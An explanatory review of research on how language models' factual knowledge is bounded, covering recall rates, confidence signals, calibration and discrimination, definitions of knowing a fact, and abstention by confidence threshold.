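# Graded and sharp knowledge boundaries in language models, and abstention by threshold

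## Knowing, confidence and abstention in language models

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text. It picks up facts in the process, and people use it to look things up. It answers some factual questions reliably and gets others wrong every time. It answers many others correctly only some of the time, and these cases are awkward to describe.

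Suppose someone asks a model eight times, each in a fresh conversation, which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The model gives the correct answer, "Idaho", five times, "Wyoming" twice and "Texas" once. These answers don't settle whether it knows the fact. Pure guessing is a poor explanation, because someone guessing evenly among five western states would say "Idaho" five or more times in eight only about once in a hundred tries. But a model's guesses need not be even, and it may simply favor Idaho whenever rodeo comes up. Also, a person who knew the answer would not say "Wyoming" a quarter of the time.

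Whether the model should answer is a separate matter, and it depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. The share of repeated answers that are correct, here five in eight or about 63%, is the model's *recall rate* for the question. Someone playing a pub quiz would happily answer at those odds. Under the instruction "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", the model should reply "I don't know", provided it can tell that its chance of being right is 63% and not 95%. A good deal of research is about whether models can tell this.

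### Stored facts, sampling and guesses

The model produced the eight replies from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without being given any documents. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes models that rely on their own parameters from models with a search engine or another tool. Search lets a model answer questions it has stored nothing about, but the model still has to determine when a search is worthwhile and what to do when a retrieved page contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given. The *knowledge boundary*, roughly the line between the questions a model can answer from its parameters and those it cannot, therefore matters with or without tools, though it is easier to study without them.

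The replies vary because of sampling. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature 1, tokens are selected in proportion to their probabilities, so an "Idaho" with a probability of 63% appears in about five replies out of eight. At temperature 0, the software always selects the most probable token, so all eight replies would be "Idaho". The model's knowledge is the same at both temperatures, so a consistent answer at temperature 0 is not evidence of firm knowledge.

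Most test scores hide this kind of uncertainty. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point it couldn't get by admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy, at 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, the newer one got 46% right and the older one 24%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that guessing is the best policy under any such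 scoring. They propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the text of the question, which sets how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score.

Some leaderboards now report accuracy and hallucination separately. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Its weakness is that a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows few facts.

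### Four ways to read confidence

To withhold doubtful answers, a model needs some estimate of which answers are doubtful. Researchers mostly get this estimate from four sources.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. The model has already computed a probability for each token in its answer, and multiplying them gives a probability for the whole answer. This probability depends on the wording as much as on the fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one. When the team offered lettered options, so that each answer was a single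 token, the probabilities from their larger models matched the frequency of right answers well.

Measuring agreement among samples avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the largest group. For the rodeo question this gives five in eight, which equals the recall rate only because the most common answer is correct. If the model had given the wrong answer "Wyoming" five times, agreement would be the same, but the recall rate would be at most three in eight. Agreement works when a model's wrong answers vary, as when OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of a researcher's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew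 three extra answers from each of two models for each of 100 trivia questions. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

P(True) turns the problem into a true-or-false question. The researcher shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability on the word "True". In the version that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use, only two tokens count:

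P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_True − ℓ_False))

Here ℓ is the raw score the model computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for "True" gives 88%. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the name P(True), found that it tended to stay near 50%, and so was uninformative, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Including twenty examples made it much more reliable. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, and that the gap is widest for some of the wrong answers.

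Stated confidence is the number or words a model gives when asked how sure it is. It takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but it is easily distorted. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. The researchers then let the models either answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. Under this scoring, passing makes sense only when a model is less than two-thirds sure, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

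### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Two properties determine whether a confidence signal is useful. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the probabilities stated. A signal can easily have one without the other. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

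| Model | Confidence | Questions | Correct | Answered under a "more than 75% sure" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| B | 15% | 40 | 6 | 0 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model A, a case that Yona and colleagues also use, has no discrimination, so no threshold makes it answer some questions and skip others. It answers none under the 75% rule and would answer all 100 under a 50% rule, getting 40 wrong. Under the 75% rule, Model B answers 60 questions and gets 54 right. The share of questions a model answers is its *coverage*, so coverage under the 75% rule is 0% for A and 60% for B.

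The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Model B scores 0.875. If B's confidences were 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 15%, its AUROC would not change, but it would be badly calibrated and the 75% rule would accept every answer. Relabelling the confidences using a set of marked questions would fix B's calibration, but it could not make Model A's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

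Real signals can behave somewhat like Model A. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, after adjusting each signal to fit observed accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Stated confidence had a smaller error than agreement (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed close to the average accuracy. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also takes into account how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and putting 28% on every question would score about 0.20. Agreement did better on this measure, scoring 0.147 against 0.171 for stated confidence.

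Meyer and colleagues found instead that stated confidence was the better signal on their trivia questions, with an AUROC of about 0.95 against less than 0.80 for agreement. However, they used only three extra samples where Ghosh and colleagues used ten, and each model made only eight or nine errors, so a couple of questions could change the figures substantially. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions and finds no clear winner, and none good enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether token probability or stated confidence ranks higher can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

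It seems fairly settled that models are usually mediocre at discriminating between their right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROCs for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% by abstention discarded 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still discarded about 28%. The trivia result of Meyer and colleagues is well above that range, but their models got more than 90% of the questions right, and rare facts are a harder test.

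### Confidence before an answer

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model could estimate its chances of answering correctly from the question alone, before any answer existed. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", and fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model with an extra output to predict it. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and added 30 copies of the question to the training data, one labelled "I know" for each right answer and one labelled "I don't know" for each wrong one. If 20 answers were right, the target was therefore 20/30, the model's recall rate on that question.

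On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. They generalized less well to a task of guessing the last word of a passage, where the AUROC fell to 0.61 and recovered to 0.85 only when the training included that task too. The rodeo question comes from this work. Its P(IK) was 18% when the question appeared alone and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame came before it.

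This could be self-knowledge or just a sense of which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size trained on different text. Each model gave higher P(IK) to the questions that it alone got right than to those that only the other got right, but the difference was around six percentage points. This suggests that P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge and a lot of general question difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model's answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it became useful did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

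The target also has a flaw, which Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with pointing out. A high rate of correct answers may not indicate knowledge when a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random.

A model's confidence generally separates its right answers from its wrong ones better when measured after it answers than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after. The gains for factual recall were modest, perhaps because writing down a remembered name provides less information than working through a problem.

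### Reasons for not answering

Models sometimes decline questions for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), groups the reasons for declining by the query, the model and human values. A query may be ambiguous or ask for something nobody could know, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or an answer may endanger someone's safety or privacy. The survey calls all of these abstention. When discussing knowledge boundaries, *abstention* should mean only declining for lack of knowledge, and the other cases need different names.

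One way to distinguish a model's reasons for not answering is to imagine giving it more facts. A model that abstains on a question about an Idaho rodeo would answer it after reading enough about Idaho, so the right response may differ between models. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is following a policy, and may already know the chemistry. No amount of reading would help with a birthday that was never recorded or a question that rests on a false premise, so "I don't know" is the right reply from every model.

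The wording of a reply often doesn't distinguish these cases. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of expression, from a flat statement that the model cannot assist to an admission that it lacks knowledge or certainty, and note that researchers often find them by searching for key words. "I can't help with that" could reflect policy or ignorance, and a test that counts both as abstentions will understate a cautious model's coverage. A model can also do well on a test full of unanswerable questions by spotting odd questions, without detecting the limits of its own knowledge.

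### Three things that look alike

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions on a topic correctly, with an average stated confidence of 60%, could be in at least three quite different situations.

The facts may be half-known, so that the model answers each question correctly in about 60% of many attempts, as with the rodeo question. A confidence of 60% is then correct for every question, and the model has no finer differences between the questions to detect.

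The topic may instead be a mixture of known and unknown facts. Of 100 questions, the model gets the same 60 right every time and the other 40 wrong every time, so its 60% accuracy is an average that doesn't describe any single question. A confidence threshold works very well here because the model's confidence is high on the 60 and low on the 40.

Alternatively, the knowledge may be just as sharp, with the same 60 questions known and the same 40 unknown, but the model can barely distinguish the two groups and states about 60% confidence for every question. A rule to abstain below 75% would then suppress 60 answers that the model would have got right every time.

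Asking a model each question repeatedly exposes half-known facts, because sharp knowledge gives recall rates near 0 or 1, while half-known facts give rates in between. To distinguish a plain mixture of known and unknown facts from one where the model's confidence only weakly reflects which facts it knows, one can compare its confidence on the questions it always gets right with its confidence on those it always gets wrong.

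## Three ways to define a knowledge boundary

A question is easy to classify if a model always answers it correctly or always gets it wrong, but not if the results are mixed, as with the rodeo question's five right answers in eight. Researchers have handled such questions by setting a cutoff between known and unknown, by adding a category between the two, or by reporting a number instead of a category. All three approaches start from the recall rate, written g(q) for a question q.

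### A cut-off, a middle zone or a degree

With a cut-off, the model knows the answer to q if g(q) > τ, and otherwise does not. The researcher chooses τ (tau), often 0.5. This sorts every question into known or unknown, so researchers can count known facts and compare models. But the label discards most of the information in g(q). At τ = 0.5, the rodeo question gets the same "known" label as a question the model never misses, and a question at 49% gets the same "unknown" label as one it never gets right. Labels near the cut-off are also unreliable. A model with a true recall rate of 60% on a question gets at least five of eight answers right only about 59% of the time, so two researchers running the same test would label the question differently almost half the time.

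A researcher can define a middle zone with two thresholds, for example by counting an answer as known if g(q) is at least 0.9, unknown if it is at most 0.1, and half-known in between. Sampling noise will then rarely change a label from known to unknown, and the researcher can see how many cases are doubtful. But questions at 15% and 85% get the same label, even though a model following a "more than 75% sure" rule should decline the first and answer the second. Some researchers count an answer as known only if the model is always right and unknown only if it is never right, which makes the size of the zone depend on how many times they ask. A model with a 95% recall rate has about a two-thirds chance of being right all eight times if asked eight times, but less than a 1% chance of being right all hundred times if asked a hundred times.

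The third option is to treat knowledge as a degree and report g(q) without a threshold. This keeps all the information but gives no count of how many facts the model knows. An average recall rate can't replace that count, because it can be the same whether the model half-knows every fact or knows some and not others, so one has to show the whole distribution of g(q).

The degree seems the best starting point for deciding when to abstain. A threshold such as 75% depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, not on what "know" means. A researcher who has reduced g(q) to "known" can't recover the number to compare with the threshold.

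Philosophers have similar options for words such as "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. This is the sorites paradox, and it also applies to recall rates. If a model that is right in 1,000 attempts out of 1,000 knows the answer, and one fewer right answer never seems to turn knowledge into ignorance, then a model that is never right also knows the answer. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three theories among the most popular responses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains each of them. The epistemic theory, which corresponds to the cut-off, holds that a sharp line exists but nobody can find out where it is. Supervaluationists accept many places for the line and call a claim true only if it holds for all of them. If any τ from 0.5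 to 0.9 is acceptable, a question at 95% is known, one at 30% is unknown, and the rodeo question is neither, which gives a middle zone. Degree theorists say that "the model knows this" can itself be more or less true. The usual objection to a middle zone also applies here, since the zone has two sharp edges and these are no easier to believe in than a single sharp line.

More data can settle only some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better test would resolve, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could resolve. A few thousand more samples would show whether the model's true recall rate on the rodeo question exceeds 60%, so that is a relative case. It is an absolute case whether 60% is enough to count as knowing.

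### Which wordings count

A model may succeed with one wording of a question about a fact and fail with another. A definition of knowing the fact, as opposed to answering a single question about it, therefore needs a rule for combining results across wordings.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort facts into three classes. For each wording of the prompt, they check whether the probability of the right answer exceeds a threshold ε, set somewhere above 0.5. A fact is "prompt-agnostic" knowledge if the probability exceeds ε for every wording, "prompt-sensitive" if it does so for only some, and "unanswerable" if it does so for none. They count both prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts as inside the knowledge boundary, so a fact needs only one wording that works to be included.

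The measured boundary then depends on how thoroughly one searches for that wording. On a set of simple facts called PARAREL, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model got 34% right when asked each question in one randomly chosen wording, and 55% when a correct answer to any of the set's paraphrases counted. An algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the prompt to make the right answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning, raised the figure to 71%. For GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the same three methods gave 9%, 18% and 48%.

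A search for prompts that produce the right answer might put that answer in the prompt. To check, Yin and colleagues ran the search on false facts, where success would suggest that the prompt had supplied the answer. LLaMA 2 produced the false answer for 3.4% of them, compared with 3.3% using ordinary paraphrases, and for none of the invented biology facts in another set. The extra facts found by the search therefore seem to be real knowledge, though few users would think of the wording needed to elicit them.

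In a survey of the field, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, separate what researchers have tested from what the model contains. They define three boundaries, one inside another. The *outward* boundary encloses the facts that a model gets right in all the wordings somebody has tried. The *parametric* boundary encloses those it would get right in at least one possible wording, and the *universal* boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put as a question and answer. The three boundaries produce four types of knowledge:

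| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Probability of the answer is above ε for every tested wording |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Above ε for some possible wording, below ε for some tested one |
| Model-specific unknown | Below ε for every possible wording |
| Model-agnostic unknown | Humans have no question and answer that express it |

The survey's example of the last type is the date on which Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars, which no model could know.

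As researchers test more wordings, the outward boundary can only shrink, because a fact must pass all of them, while the boundary that Yin and colleagues measure can only grow, because a fact needs to pass just one. Under either rule, a fact that a model recalls in nine wordings out of ten gets the same label as one it recalls in one out of ten. Neither rule is much help in deciding whether the model should answer a user, because that depends on the recall rate for the wording the user chose.

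### Four classes from 170 attempts

The most detailed scheme in regular use splits its middle zone in two. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which facts were new to a model before they fine-tuned it (trained it further on a chosen set of examples). They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in ten prompts, each starting with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. The last column below shows how often the model answered test questions in each class correctly after fine-tuning on a natural mixture of all four classes.

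| Class | Answers at temperature 0 | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Right after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% | 98% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% | 68% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | 14% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | 2% |

The capital of Belize's Toledo District was a MaybeKnown fact because the model output the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", with some prompts and "Belmopan" with others.

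The steady fall in the last column suggests that the classes reflect real differences in knowledge. Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts alone, instead of HighlyKnown ones alone, also raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60% to 70%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown ones. This improvement would be hard to explain if the middle classes were just measurement noise.

The boundary between Unknown and WeaklyKnown is more fragile. A fact is Unknown if the model never gets it right in 170 attempts, and a single right answer moves it to WeaklyKnown, which Gekhman and colleagues count as a kind of knowledge. If the right answer turned up in 1% of samples and the samples were independent, 16 samples would include it about 15% of the time and 160 samples about 80% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues found that using fewer than ten prompts put more answerable questions in the Unknown class.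 One of their WeaklyKnown examples asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and a model could easily arrive at the answer, "journalist", by guessing common occupations.

Researchers still use the scheme, but sometimes without its middle categories. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. This makes for a clean experiment on learning and forgetting, but on the 2024 figures it would also exclude the 40% of questions for which an abstention rule is hardest to follow.

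### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

None of these definitions explains why a model fails. If a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tries to separate these two cases using only the model's answers.

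Each fact in their test links two things mentioned in a Wikipedia passage. A direct question asks for whichever comes later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. For each question they sample eight answers at temperature 1, calculate g(q), and apply a cut-off of 0.5. They then use two definitions:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that resemble its training text. In one task it receives the passage up to the point where the answer would appear and has to continue. In the other it receives the passage followed by a direct question.
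- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a formal and a conversational wording.

The researchers test encoding without "thinking", the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, and test knowledge both with and without it. This gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of the 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models available at the time, and Gemma 3 27B is a smaller open model.

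| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

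The test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, including multiple-choice versions. An AI model wrote the questions and filtered out those with more than one possible answer, and the researchers checked the facts that the strongest models kept missing. Frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored many more facts but couldn't produce a good part of the additional ones when asked.

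Rare facts show the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from how the definitions count passes. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if the passage gave it no help. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is likely to pass the next, so the counting rule probably explains less of the gap than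 this example suggests. Still, "encodes 98%, knows 72%" is not a like-for-like comparison. The passages also give clues, as in one of the paper's examples, where the text names three founding members of the band Love and Money before the model has to supply the bassist. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but a passage like that narrows the possible answers in a way that a bare question doesn't.

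Calderon and colleagues found a smaller effect of wording than Yin and colleagues did. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing formal with conversational wordings, and none showed a significant difference. The two results may be compatible. The tests compare overall success rates, so they would miss answers that change from right to wrong if about as many change the other way, whereas Yin and colleagues counted every fact that a model got right under any wording. Yin and colleagues also used much smaller and older models.

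An appendix to the paper repeats the analysis with five other values of τ to check whether the findings depend on it. The strictest value, 0.99, in practice requires every graded answer to be right, whereas 0.5 requires five out of eight. The percentages in the profiles change because some facts have recall rates between these thresholds, but the conclusions hold. Frontier models still encode nearly everything at 0.99, recall failures account for a larger share of the errors as τ rises, and at every value more than 10% of facts are known only with thinking. The choice of τ therefore matters little for the claim that recall is the bottleneck, but a statement such as "this model knows 72% of the facts" is incomplete without the value of τ.

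Calderon and colleagues leave out replies that are neither right nor wrong, including refusals to answer, when they calculate g(q). A model that answered "I don't know" seven times and correctly once would therefore score a perfect 1. The excluded replies made up less than 5% of their data because they had instructed the models to give only short answers. Researchers studying a model trained to abstain would have to report these replies separately.

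### Cases that divide the definitions

Suppose a model gets a question right in four samples out of eight. Under Calderon and colleagues' rule, it doesn't know the fact, because it must be right more than half the time, and one more right answer could reverse the verdict. The four-class scheme might classify the same fact as HighlyKnown. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 50% and five wrong answers have 10% each, the model always gives the right one at temperature 0. Treating knowledge as a matter of degree avoids these conflicting verdicts, but eight samples are still too few to measure it precisely. Four out of eight is compatible with a true recall rate anywhere from about 16% to 84% (a 95% confidence interval), so it can't show whether the model should answer under a 75% rule. Calderon and colleagues chose eight samples to keep percentages for the whole test stable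 to within half a point, not to judge individual questions.

A model may also answer a question correctly but fail its reverse. For example, it may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig there. Among facts that GPT-5 encodes, it passed both direct questions for 83% and both reverse questions for 74%. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse versions were no longer harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Models therefore seem to encode the link in both directions, even when they can use it in only one. Calderon and colleagues count such a fact as not known, which makes sense for a claim about facts. It would be a bad basis for abstention, because a model that declined the direct question because it would fail the reverse one would withhold a correct answer. Schemes that label each question separately work better for abstention.

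The multiple-choice result raises the possibility that a model can recognize an answer it never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge around this. They collect many candidate answers to a question, use the model to score each one, and calculate

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

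K = 1 means perfect knowledge, written K\*. Like g(q), K is a matter of degree, but on a different scale. A model that ranked answers at random would average K = 0.5, so 0.5 means no knowledge. K also depends on where the scores come from. The team compared output scores, such as token probability and P(True), with a probe of the model's internal activations.

They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer by hand where it had not come up. The probe measured more knowledge than any of the output scores, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. When they asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. K was 3/8 by token probability, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the probe. This case proves little, because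 a random ranking would put the two right answers above the four wrong ones one time in 15. However, for 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the right answer to have a probability below 1%.

Those facts have K = 1 and a recall rate of practically zero, so the four-class scheme would almost certainly label them Unknown. Whether that label is a mistake depends on the task. The model may well choose correctly if the user offers a list of options. If the user asks an open question, it will answer wrongly, so it should abstain whatever its activations encode. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. It reached 32% when the right answer was added to the samples.

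Thinking moves the boundary in a more usable way. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mostly helps a model find a stored fact, and seldom helps it work out the answer from other facts. These models also became more likely to get nearly all eight answers right. That doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that thinking just makes answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. This explanation does fit the Gemma 3 models, which more often got at least one answer right but were less consistent. They had no such training and reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. A recall rate should therefore always be reported with the test conditions.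 For about 15% of the facts in WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro should abstain if it has to reply at once but could answer if it has time to think.

Lucky guesses are the hardest case for any definition based on counting right answers. A model might know nothing about individual television presenters and say "journalist" whenever it is asked for a presenter's occupation. If 40% of them are journalists, its recall rate is 1 for the journalists and 0 for the other presenters. The boundary looks perfectly sharp, but the model knows nothing about any individual on either side of it. On the epistemic theory in philosophy, too, a classification that is right by luck is not knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem in *Inside-Out* by choosing relations that are hard to guess, such as spouses and record labels. The reverse questions in WikiProfile also help, because a habit of saying "journalist"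 won't produce a particular presenter's name. More samples would not help, since the model would say "journalist" every time. With no other information, its best confidence for each presenter is 40%, so under a 75% rule it should decline all of these questions, including those with a recall rate of 1.

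## Whether knowledge fades gradually or stops abruptly

Models are accurate on questions about famous people and places, inaccurate on questions about obscure ones, and moderately accurate across a wide range in between, so knowledge fades gradually across topics. Knowledge of a single fact may not fade gradually, because 60% accuracy on a topic could come from a mixture of known and unknown facts or from a set of half-known ones.

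### Accuracy falls with popularity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) traces the basic pattern to two papers from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. Mallen and colleagues found that models are unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieved documents help where the model's memory fails.

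Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which only approximate how often the training text mentions a fact. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted mentions directly. They labelled the people, places and organizations mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained small models (170 million to 1 billion parameters) on that text alone. They could then count the passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in a standard test, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

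The same work examined thousands of copies of the models saved during training. The models learned frequent facts more than rare ones, and also forgot them more, presumably because a model can only forget what it has learned. So a fact inside the boundary at one point in training may be outside it later.

Some, but not all, larger models also show the gradient. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, then compared the lists with facts extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. They grouped the subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each group. The last three columns give what they call recall, which is the share of the reference facts that a model's list covered, not the recall rate g(q).

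| Wikidata statements | Share of subjects | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 50 or more | 5% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Part of this slope may come from the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and as few as 5 or 10 for a less popular one. A model that follows these suggestions will write less about an obscure subject regardless of how much it knows. The suggested numbers do seem to matter, because GPT-5.4's recall rose from 21% to 27% when they were raised in another experiment.

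Llama 4 Scout's flat line is probably weak evidence about its knowledge too. The model listed few of the reference facts about anybody, famous or not, and ranked below a much smaller Gemma model overall. A different prompt, which requested the relevant relations first and then each answer, raised its combined score for precision and recall from 0.11 to 0.20, so the standard prompt evidently failed to elicit some of its knowledge.

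### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li wanted to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. A model can't work out a fact such as a founding year by reasoning, so it has to have stored it. The number of obscure facts a model knows therefore gives a rough idea of how many parameters it has. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easy ones ask about well-known facts, and some of the hardest ask for the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

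Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or to tier 7 if none of the six does. Li then tested other models and used 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, to calculate how much accuracy rose in each tier for every tenfold increase in size.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
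|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

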